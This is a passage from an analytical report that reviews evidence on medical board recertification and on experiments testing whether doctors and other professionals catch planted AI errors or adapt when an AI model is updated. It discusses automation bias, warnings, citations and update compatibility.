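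The doctors had treated all these patients in the two years before starting the assessment, so nothing they learned from the questions could have affected the patients' outcomes. The study therefore shows that performance on the questions reflects competence, but it cannot show whether answering them makes doctors more competent.

Testing is still valuable because it can reveal a weakness that outcomes would take many years to show. The average doctor in the study accounted for about 65 of the hospital stays. At the rates above, 65 stays would lead to about 3.3 deaths under a doctor from the bottom quarter and 3.1 under one from the top, a difference no hospital could detect in one doctor's record. Tests can likewise reveal weaknesses in supervising AI that would take many years to show up as serious errors.

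Other studies have found similar results. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports on 7,089 internists and 25 tests and treatments that rarely help patients. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6% received at least one of them, compared with 31% for the bottom quarter. The lead author, Jonathan Vandergrift, leaves open whether doctors who raise their scores will order fewer of these services.

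One study that ABMS describes resembles the problem of keeping up with a changing AI model. Between 2009 and 2017, guidelines changed to discourage routine opioid prescriptions for new back pain, so a rule that many doctors had learned became obsolete. Doctors who did well on ABIM's examination, a general test of medical knowledge, were less likely to keep prescribing opioids than those who did poorly. If this result carries over to AI, a test of lasting knowledge might identify the staff who adjust fastest to a new model, but nobody has shown that it does.

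### Whether the quarterly questions teach anything

*Performances of family practice diplomates on successive mandatory recertification examinations* found that family doctors' scores declined from their first certification through each later one, despite decades of compulsory examinations. The researchers suggest that doctors narrow their practice over the years and then do worse on an examination that covers the whole field. The study had no exempt group, so it cannot show whether scores would have fallen further without the requirement.

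The boards designed the quarterly format to teach as well as test. Almanac's *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (2025) summarises the most direct evidence that it teaches. Virani, Fleischer and Peterson used 9,699 doctors from the 2008 examination to build a model that predicts a doctor's next score. They applied it to 12,851 doctors from the following three years, who could choose between quarterly questions and the one-day examination. Those who chose the quarterly questions scored 39 points higher than predicted, on a 200-to-800 scale. The researchers credit spaced repetition and immediate feedback.

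The two formats differ in testing conditions as well as teaching. According to *Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Wang, 2024), doctors have about 1.3 minutes per question in the one-day examination and may not look anything up, while in the quarterly format they have five minutes and can search the internet. Of 298 questions used in both, 43% became easier in the quarterly format and 20% became harder. The questions that became easier were mostly ones a quick search could answer.

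The board corrects for this by recalculating how difficult each question is, so the average doctor should gain nothing from the extra time. But a doctor who is unusually good at searching still gains, and the correction cannot separate that skill from medical knowledge. High performers scored about 100 points above their predicted scores, while doctors who were predicted to fail scored below theirs. Search skill could explain part of this pattern, and so could persistence, because the board marks unanswered questions as wrong. If the format does teach, weaker doctors seem to learn the least from it.

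Survey results are more positive. In ABIM's *Survey finds many physicians report learning and changing patient care* (2025), 73% of general internists said the questions had led to actual or intended changes in how they treat patients. ABMS's *Board Certified Physicians Say Assessments Support Learning* (2025) reports that the survey covered 1,451 doctors who had enrolled in 2022 and were still taking part, so it excluded anyone who had dropped out. In a later ABIM survey, the figure was 49%.

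Gray and colleagues asked the same of endocrinologists, who treat diabetes and other hormonal diseases, and 1,015 of 1,649 replied. About 54% of those treating patients said they had changed their care or planned to, and 47% had already made changes. Doctors with the lowest scores were more likely to say that their reports had led them to study (77%, against 60% of the highest scorers), but no more likely to report a change in care. The researchers could not verify the reported changes, and they caution that the answers do not prove cause and effect. The assessment platform also contained a link to the survey, so some doctors may have been reluctant to criticize the questions to the board that certifies them.

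### The dispute over the boards' evidence

Hudes (2026), a gastroenterologist, makes the critics' case in *MOC patient outcomes*. He argues that the boards rely on statistical associations, that no major randomised study has shown better outcomes for patients whose doctors take part, and that the boards have not opened their data to outsiders. He also asks why tens of thousands of older doctors remain exempt if regular testing is essential to safety. An earlier review from a Texas university, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013), found no strong support for the assumption that recertified internists' patients have better outcomes.

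Many doctors share these doubts. In a 2016 survey of more than 4,500 doctors, cited by ABMS, 24% thought the activities were relevant to their patients and 14% thought they were worth the time and effort. In 2014 the American Medical Association asked the boards to drop the examinations and let doctors recertify through courses of their choice.

Hudes overstates parts of his case. He complains that supporters cite studies of measures such as laboratory tests when they should look at deaths and readmissions, but the 2025 hospital study had measured both eight months before he wrote. His figure of 150 hours a year spent on compliance is for a hypothetical doctor. His central objection still stands, because neither the hospital study nor any other study of scores tests whether the requirement improves care.

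The boards reply that doctors are poor judges of what they don't know. ABMS cites research in which people's ratings of their own skill barely matched outside assessments, and the weakest performers misjudged themselves the most. So doctors who choose their own courses may miss important gaps in their knowledge. This is a good argument for testing people before deciding what to teach them, and it also applies to staff who use AI. But the research does not show that doctors fill the gaps a test reveals.

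ABIM also cites a Canadian review of 44 studies and more than a million doctors, in which better examination results were associated with better care and fewer complaints. ABIM calls the review independent. It is independent of ABIM, but some of its researchers work for the Medical Council of Canada, which runs licensing examinations. The review is further evidence that examinations detect competence, which is no longer the main point in dispute. The boards are more cautious in their guidelines than in their publicity about whether the new format improves care. In the guidelines, they expect better care "in theory" and call for research to test this.

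Much of the research comes from the boards themselves. ABIM produced the comparison of internists certified in 1989 and 1991, and its staff led the studies of hospital deaths and low-value services. Bruce Landon, a Harvard professor who worked on both of those studies, has received consulting fees from ABIM. ABIM also employs six of the endocrinologist survey's seven authors. Both studies of the family-medicine board's examination came from the board itself, and staff and directors of the anaesthesiology board took part in the research on licence sanctions.

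These ties are a reason for caution, especially about how the boards present their results, but disappointing findings have still been published. Two board-linked studies compared doctors who had to recertify with doctors who did not, and both reported no clear effect on their main outcome.

The boards could run a much better test at little cost. They already decide which questions each doctor receives, so they could send opioid questions to a random half of doctors and questions on another topic to the rest, then compare the two groups' prescriptions a year later. ABMS began funding outside researchers in 2024, and this test would be a good use of that money. A large employer could test its AI training the same way, by sending questions about checking citations to a random half of its staff and then comparing the two groups' files.

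### A certificate for working with AI

If medicine is a guide, staff who score high on a certification exam in AI safety or AI use would probably do somewhat better work on average, and an employer could give them the riskiest files to review. The medical evidence gives much less reason to expect that requiring everyone to take the exam would improve their work.

The larger problem is the questions. Medical boards already have to watch for questions that too many candidates have seen or whose difficulty has shifted, and they recheck their answer keys. In a test about AI models, the correct answers themselves would keep changing. The number of replacements needed to keep the bank at full size is:

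new questions per year = questions about current models × 12 ÷ average life of an answer in months

An exam might have a bank of 300 questions, 100 of them about the models now in use. If the answers to those 100 stay true for five years on average, the examiners must write 20 new questions a year. If the average is one year, they must write 100. If it is three months, the guess used earlier for short-lived facts, they must write 400, which is more than the whole bank.

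If examiners don't keep up with changes to the models, candidates lose marks for up-to-date answers, while those who remember the old model still get full marks. With enough questions like this, people with outdated knowledge would be more likely to be certified.

New questions also have to be tested. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the family-medicine board usually estimates the difficulty of its regular questions from 2,500 to 15,000 responses, and that of its trial questions from 160 to 960. A bank with 500 analysts would have to try a new question on a large share of them to learn how hard it was, and by then the answer might have changed. Checking that scores predict good work takes even longer. The hospital study used scores from 2022 and 2023 and was published in 2025. By then AI tools had become far better at answering medical questions, and ABIM lets doctors use them. Gray and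 colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how this affects what the scores mean.

Employers could avoid some of these problems by counting only durable knowledge towards the certificate. Candidates might have to compare a summary with its source and find the unsupported claim, or explain what a published error rate leaves out. Examiners could reuse such questions for years, replacing only those that leak.

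Whenever the model changes, practitioners could receive short, ungraded questions about the current version, with immediate explanations. Medical boards have used their platforms similarly. During the Zika outbreak, the obstetrics board used its quarterly assessment to send its doctors information about the virus and check whether they had learned it.

Language models can make the questions less work to write. The family-medicine board is building these models into its self-assessment platform to generate material, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Advance Certification, Physician Learning, and Diagnostic Excellence* (2025). For a question about an AI assistant, someone would still have to run the case on the version that staff use and correct the answer key when the assistant's behaviour changes.

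## Experiments on whether trained professionals catch AI errors

An exam can show that a doctor knows AI assistants make mistakes, but not that she will notice one while diagnosing a patient. Researchers have studied this by giving people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and recording what they do with it. The system usually stays the same throughout the experiment, so participants' knowledge of it doesn't go out of date. Even with this advantage, trained and experienced people accept many wrong answers.

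### The four outcomes of advice

Automation bias includes following a wrong recommendation and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite mistake is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes, so researchers have to count how often people accept and reject advice when it is correct and when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI assistant gives a bank analyst 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong. She accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The bank then adds a warning that the assistant makes mistakes. The warning makes her more cautious, and she rejects a random quarter of the answers she would have accepted before.

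| Outcome | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 540 |
| Right advice rejected | 180 | 360 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60 | 70 |

The warning has not made her any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because 5.3% of the answers she accepts are wrong in both columns (40 of 760 and 30 of 570). She accepts 10 fewer wrong answers, but also 180 fewer right ones. If the bank counted only the wrong answers she accepted, it would conclude that the warning had cut errors by a quarter. The warning may still be worthwhile if a wrong answer could cost the bank a fortune and rejecting a right one takes her five minutes.

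Many experiments ask participants to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. Researchers usually analyse only the decisions in which the two answers differed, because if a participant had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI, the AI did not cause the mistake.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In this trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

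Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those three was probably larger than 14 points. It was about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the other cases.

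The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but it can't show whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done just as well or much worse.

The 14 points may also overstate automation bias. A doctor who catches every planted error must still work through those cases without help, while doctors in the other group are given correct answers, so she would probably score lower than they do. In a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained doctors scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. That is close to the estimated 28-point gap on the altered cases, so the loss of good advice could explain much of it. The doctors and test conditions differed, however, so the match may be a coincidence. A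 third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from automation bias.

In the related trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. This suggests that the doctors also made the opposite mistake, ignoring or overruling much of its correct advice.

### Citations that persuade

Many assistants now cite their sources, which should make errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong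 answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 of these decisions (92%) when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one did. When the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, physicians switched to CORA's 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% if none did.

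They had good reason to trust answers that appeared to have support. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise. Because a good source is evidence that an answer is right, wrong answers that have one are much harder to recognise.

The finding shows a limit of one of the most durable rules in training on AI use, which is to open the source before relying on a citation. These physicians had the sources in front of them and had to rate each one, yet they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where a source seemed to support a wrong one. Opening the source helps people catch sources that are irrelevant or don't exist. It helps less when a source appears to support a wrong answer, because the reader then needs knowledge of the subject to catch the error.

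The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so they cannot be sure that the sources changed the physicians' minds. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, although the instructions told them to judge the two separately. The numbers are also small, so the 95% interval for the 35% figure is wide, from 17% to 53%. It is still well below the interval for decisions without apparent support, 79% to 100%.

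### Why the measured rates differ

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower rate of automation bias among pathologists. In the study, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct assessments because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

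These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Chanda and colleagues, because such a rate depends on which decisions the researchers count. CORA's users gave up a right answer in 3% of all 736 decisions. They did so in 35% of the decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong, and in 65% of those where a source also seemed to support CORA. To learn how well its staff catch errors, an employer needs a figure like the 35%, because the 3% would fall if the assistant made fewer errors, even if staff became less careful.

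Rosbach and colleagues also set a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts were no more likely to abandon correct assessments, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

Experience only partly protects professionals against AI errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise concludes that young pathologists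 are the most vulnerable.

Errors in the answer key can make people seem to rely on AI more than they do. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports over-reliance in 15.6% of trials when participants were scored against the original labels of a set of medical images. The rate fell to 11.4% when the researchers left out 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8% when they also replaced the original labels with an independent radiologist's. Half of the apparent over-reliance therefore came from the test's images and labels. In all the remaining cases, the AI had missed a real abnormality and the participant had agreed with it. An employer that tests its staff with planted errors should have a second expert check the answer key first and include errors of omission, such as a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy.

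### Warnings and explanations

Warnings cost less than courses, and many AI products already carry one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful in a randomised experiment with 400 online workers. Each worker answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the plain advice, and a second saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

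The table gives the results for the logic questions, where half of the advice was wrong. A ratio of 1 would mean that people accepted right and wrong advice equally often.

| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
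| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more wrong advice, but apparently also more right advice, as in the example of the bank analyst. The increase in right advice rejected was not statistically significant. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions, and that result is fragile because it was the only significant one among the twelve such comparisons that Bo and colleagues made across both tasks. None of the three methods improved the ratio for the jars. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many logic questions they finally got right.

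On the logic questions, people gained more confidence after making the wrong decision about the advice than after making the right one. Asking staff how sure they are may therefore be a poor way to find the answers that need checking.

Bo and colleagues point out that a permanent reminder may also stop working once people are used to it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, they helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, however,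 a description of one system's weak points can become outdated when the system changes.

A warning can also vary from one answer to the next. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average of three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

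The traffic light probably worked better in this trial than it would in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Different models may make the same real errors, because developers train them on much of the same text, and the light would then be green beside a wrong answer. The researchers also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the results can't show which of them helped.

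Explanations are a less reliable remedy. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the AI gave written reasons for it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those shown that the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the technical details agreed followed its advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made the advice no more likely to be right.

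Explanations improved accuracy in the same experiment, but mainly because people followed the advice more often and the advice was usually right. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. An employer that measured only accuracy would see the improvement without realising that its staff were no better at catching errors.

### Learning from results

People might learn a system's weaknesses by using it and seeing what happens. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients, deciding whether to give each one a drug and then learning whether that patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive.

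The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, so they overrated the drug for the first group and were about right for the second. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other.

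One likely reason is that the physicians saw too few untreated patients. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much about what happens without the drug. Staff who use an AI assistant for every file have the same problem, because they never see how the work would have turned out without it.

The task was much simpler than real medicine. The physicians had no patient histories, and nobody had told them that the AI was unproven, so they may have assumed it had been tested. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. But if physicians miss a worthless label when outcomes appear on screen within seconds, they are unlikely to notice one in a clinic, where outcomes may take months.

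Being critical of the AI is not enough either. KPMG's *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* (2026) reports on a study of 523 of the firm's early-career professionals, conducted with the University of Texas at Austin. The employees worked with an AI agent on tasks that resembled their client work, and the researchers compared the results with what the agent produced alone. About 50% of the employees did better than the agent, 26% about as well and 24% worse.

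The employees who did worse than the agent had scored as well on basic skills as those who did better. They also criticised its work, but they often raised irrelevant points or steered it in the wrong direction. In terms of the four outcomes, they were rejecting right advice. A course that only urges staff to question the AI could lead more of them to do the same.

KPMG, which sells advice on workforce training, has built a training programme on these findings, and one of its executives calls the gap "coachable". The study did not test whether training narrows the gap, because it did not assign training at random. The three groups may also be less distinct than they appear. Marks for this kind of work are never exact, so chance alone would put some people above the agent's score and others below it.

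### The trial that is missing

Few trials have assigned AI training at random and then measured whether people catch more errors, because most studies train everyone. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then let them revise a diagnosis with a chatbot. Diagnoses improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently could not tell good influence from bad. Because every student received the lecture, the researchers could not tell whether it had helped.

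*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, a before-and-after study of an AI course, had no control group because the researchers expected few doctors to sit long tests twice without getting the course in return.

The studies that come closest to testing training give mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint in which a short course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that analysts became better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. In earlier studies it reviews, such training often also made people more suspicious of real images,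 much as a warning can make people reject correct advice. Blanchard and colleagues review one experiment that varied training for management consultants, but it taught them to write prompts rather than to check the replies.

The choice of measure can also hide a benefit. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) discusses an earlier attempt to teach people a model's patterns of failure, which did not improve their accuracy when they worked with it. Accuracy may be the wrong test, because someone can correctly decide not to trust the model and still be unable to solve the problem alone. When the researchers measured whether people knew when to avoid the model, they found a benefit.

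A better trial would randomly assign half the staff to take the course now and the other half a few months later. The second group would have a reason to complete the tests, and many employers stagger their courses anyway. Both groups would use the same version of the assistant to review the same realistic files, a minority of which would contain planted errors, and the researchers would report all four outcomes. Everyone would also review a few files without the assistant, to separate the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice. The researchers would repeat the test just before the second group took the course, to see how much of any benefit had lasted.

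The trial would have to be larger than most of those described here. Suppose untrained staff reject 50% of wrong answers and the course raises this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the researchers would need:

decisions per group = 7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

Only decisions about wrong answers count towards the 384. If each person sees four wrong answers, each group needs 96 people. But a person who misses one error is more likely to miss the next, so four decisions by one person provide less information than four by different people. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions, the number needed rises by 60%, to 154 per group or 308 in all. To detect a gain of 6 points, close to the average for educational meetings in medicine, the trial would need about 870 people. The three Pakistani trials had 44,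 60 and 72 participants.

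## Experiments on how people adjust when an AI model is changed

In the experiments on catching AI errors, the system usually stayed the same throughout. Other researchers have changed the system partway through, or switched between versions, to see whether people notice and adapt. These experiments most closely match the problem of obsolete knowledge, because some participants have to replace a rule that was correct when they learned it.

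### When a better model makes the work worse

People who use an AI system for a while form a mental model of it, a sense of which inputs it gets right. For example, a loan analyst may find that her AI assistant reads salaried applicants' files correctly but makes mistakes with those of the self-employed. She then redoes the self-employed files herself and accepts the assistant's reading of the others without checking it.

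Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that people can do worse work with a more accurate model if they keep the habits they learned with the old one. Suppose an analyst uses an AI assistant on 100 files, 80 from salaried applicants and 20 from self-employed ones. The old assistant gets the 80 right and the 20 wrong. The analyst has learned to redo the 20 herself, so no errors get through. A new assistant gets 15 of those 20 right but makes mistakes in 10 of the 80, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. If she still redoes all 20 self-employed files and accepts the other 80, she redoes 15 files unnecessarily and lets 10 errors through.

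Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers in a game about spotting defective objects. An AI called Marvin suggested an answer, which players could accept or replace with a correct one. They gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for replacing an answer. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, and players could learn the pattern only from their results.

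Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares. For others, it began to fail on objects it had got right before. The first group did better than players whose Marvin never changed, while the second did worse because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

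The game's payments show how expensive relearning can be. With the old assistant, the analyst would earn 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 files. With the new one and her old habits, she would earn 70 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 120 cents. Once she had learned the new pattern perfectly, she would earn 85 × 4 = 340 cents, or 20 cents more than with the old assistant. For every 100 files she handled with outdated habits, she would lose 200 cents compared with the old assistant, and she would then need 1,000 files at the higher rate to make up the loss. The result depends on the heavy penalty, which the researchers chose to imitate high-stakes work.

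The players also had an advantage over most office workers, because they saw the result of every decision. The analyst would see an error in a salaried file only if she checked that file. One in eight of those files is now wrong, so she would need to check 23 at random to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If she checked one file in 20, she would have handled 460 salaried files by then and let more than 50 errors through.

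### Measuring and training for compatibility

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors, and they measure how close it comes:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

In the analyst's case, this is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. The score covers all cases, including those the user checks anyway, where a new error does no harm. The same update can therefore suit one person and not another. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) points out that an update can improve a system while hurting individual users' performance.

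Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether offenders would reoffend, borrowers would default or hospital patients would die. Performance improved every time, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%.

The lowest figure, 40% for one of the classifiers that predicted deaths, is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the old classifier was right about 70 of 100 patients and the new one was right about 40% of those, or 28, it could be right about at most 58 patients in total, even if it got the other 30 right. The paper also says that the score is 0 "if all the errors are new", which fits a different measure, the share of the new classifier's errors that the old one also made. If so, 60% of the new classifier's errors were new. Either way, the new classifier made many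 errors where users had good reason to trust the old one.

Developers can train for compatibility. They normally adjust a classifier to minimise its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues added a second penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old model got right counts double. The first increases in λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. Training the new classifier to imitate the old one worked less well, because it also copied the old one's mistakes. Microsoft's page on *Updates in Human-AI Teams* offers developers an open-source library for measuring compatibility and training compatible models. A bank that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can measure compatibility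 on its own files before it switches.

The alternative is to retrain the users. Bansal and colleagues see this as complementary but often impractical, because updates may be too frequent and change too much for users to relearn the system. They add that it is often impossible to summarise the changes in a form people can understand.

### Updates that nobody announces

Suppliers sometimes replace a model without telling its users. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice. They asked 252 online participants to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, a Microsoft face-recognition model searched an archive for similar faces, and participants judged whether any showed the same person. For each round, the researchers randomly chose either a 2017 or a 2021 version of the model. From the second round on, participants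 said whether the model had changed since the previous round.

Participants were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance, even though they could see how many faces each version returned, on average 378 for the old one and 20 for the new one. They reported a change 57% of the time when there was one and 62% of the time when there was none. They were guessing, with a tendency to answer "different", perhaps because nearly every round used a different photograph. Mohanty and colleagues instead conclude that people were better at detecting a change (57% right) than at recognising that nothing had changed (38% right).

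The new version still affected what they did. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer results and had 46% higher odds of declaring a match. They also rated the new version as more accurate without knowing which one it was. They found 63% of the true matches among the results, compared with 56% with the old version. Their rate of false matches did not change significantly.

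Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but their percentages leave out true matches that the model failed to retrieve. In their benchmark, the old version retrieved 54% of true matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying these figures by people's success rates on the retrieved matches (56% and 63%) gives a rough estimate for person and model together of about 30% of all true matches with the old version and 48% with the new one. People can evidently benefit from an update they don't notice, and they could presumably miss a harmful one too.

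In a second study, the researchers followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such photographs. The users knew there was a new version and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody told them how the two differed. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the new version for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and chose both for the other 19.

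Users also invented explanations, some contradictory. One thought the old version concentrated more on facial features, while another thought the new one matched eyes and ears better. A third suspected that the new version read words written on the photographs. Some found the old version slower, although both took the same time. Users knew from the label "new" that something was different, but they had to guess what. The diaries don't show whether users identified more people correctly, so the study can't establish whether the announcement helped.

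People may notice an update more easily if the system explains its answers. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) gave participants AI advice on whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default. Halfway through, the researchers changed the explanations but not the recommendations. Participants noticed the change, but there was no reliable sign that they followed the advice more or less often. This was reasonable because the recommendations were the same, but the experiment doesn't show what participants would have done if the advice had got worse.

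### Showing people what changed

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an update to 280 participants. Each participant watched a program collect coloured balls on a small board while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, the researchers offered the version that best matched the corrections, which was not always an improvement. One group received only a notice that the program had changed. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw both versions on the board where they had just corrected the program, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

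When the new version was worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar board. Yet the familiar-board group rated their demonstration higher for showing how their corrections had changed the program. An organisation that asked staff which demonstration was more helpful might therefore choose the less effective one.

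The notice-only group ended up with the weakest program, but this result is not a fair test of notices. The researchers installed every update for that group automatically, so its members could not refuse a bad one. Choosing the most revealing board also requires knowing how well both versions perform. Even then, the choice can mislead, because a version that does much better on one board may do worse on most others.

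Solomon and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Zhang and others for the claim that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. A search for the title they give does not find the paper, so the claim needs other support. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) provides some. In its four experiments, people discussed questions with an AI adviser and adjusted to the quality of its advice only when told the correct answers. Otherwise, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People who miss such a large difference are unlikely to notice that a model has become slightly worse, though these experiments did not involve updates.

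### Notices, lists, examples and practice

No experiment seems to have compared all four ways of correcting people's expectations after a language model is updated. The evidence on each comes from separate studies, most of which tested something slightly different.

A notice alone probably does little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Labels that described the flaw or its consequences lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. A notice could also state the new model's accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*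 that stated accuracy affects trust, but that the effect can depend on how accurate people find the model in use.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) discusses "update cards" that would describe a new version's performance, limitations and biases. It argues that developers could hardly maintain these cards for a system that changed every other day, and that the cards would not explain why the new version reasons differently about a particular case. These are arguments rather than experimental results. In research on systems that did not change, descriptions of weak points helped people detect errors, so a short list of new weak points may well be useful.

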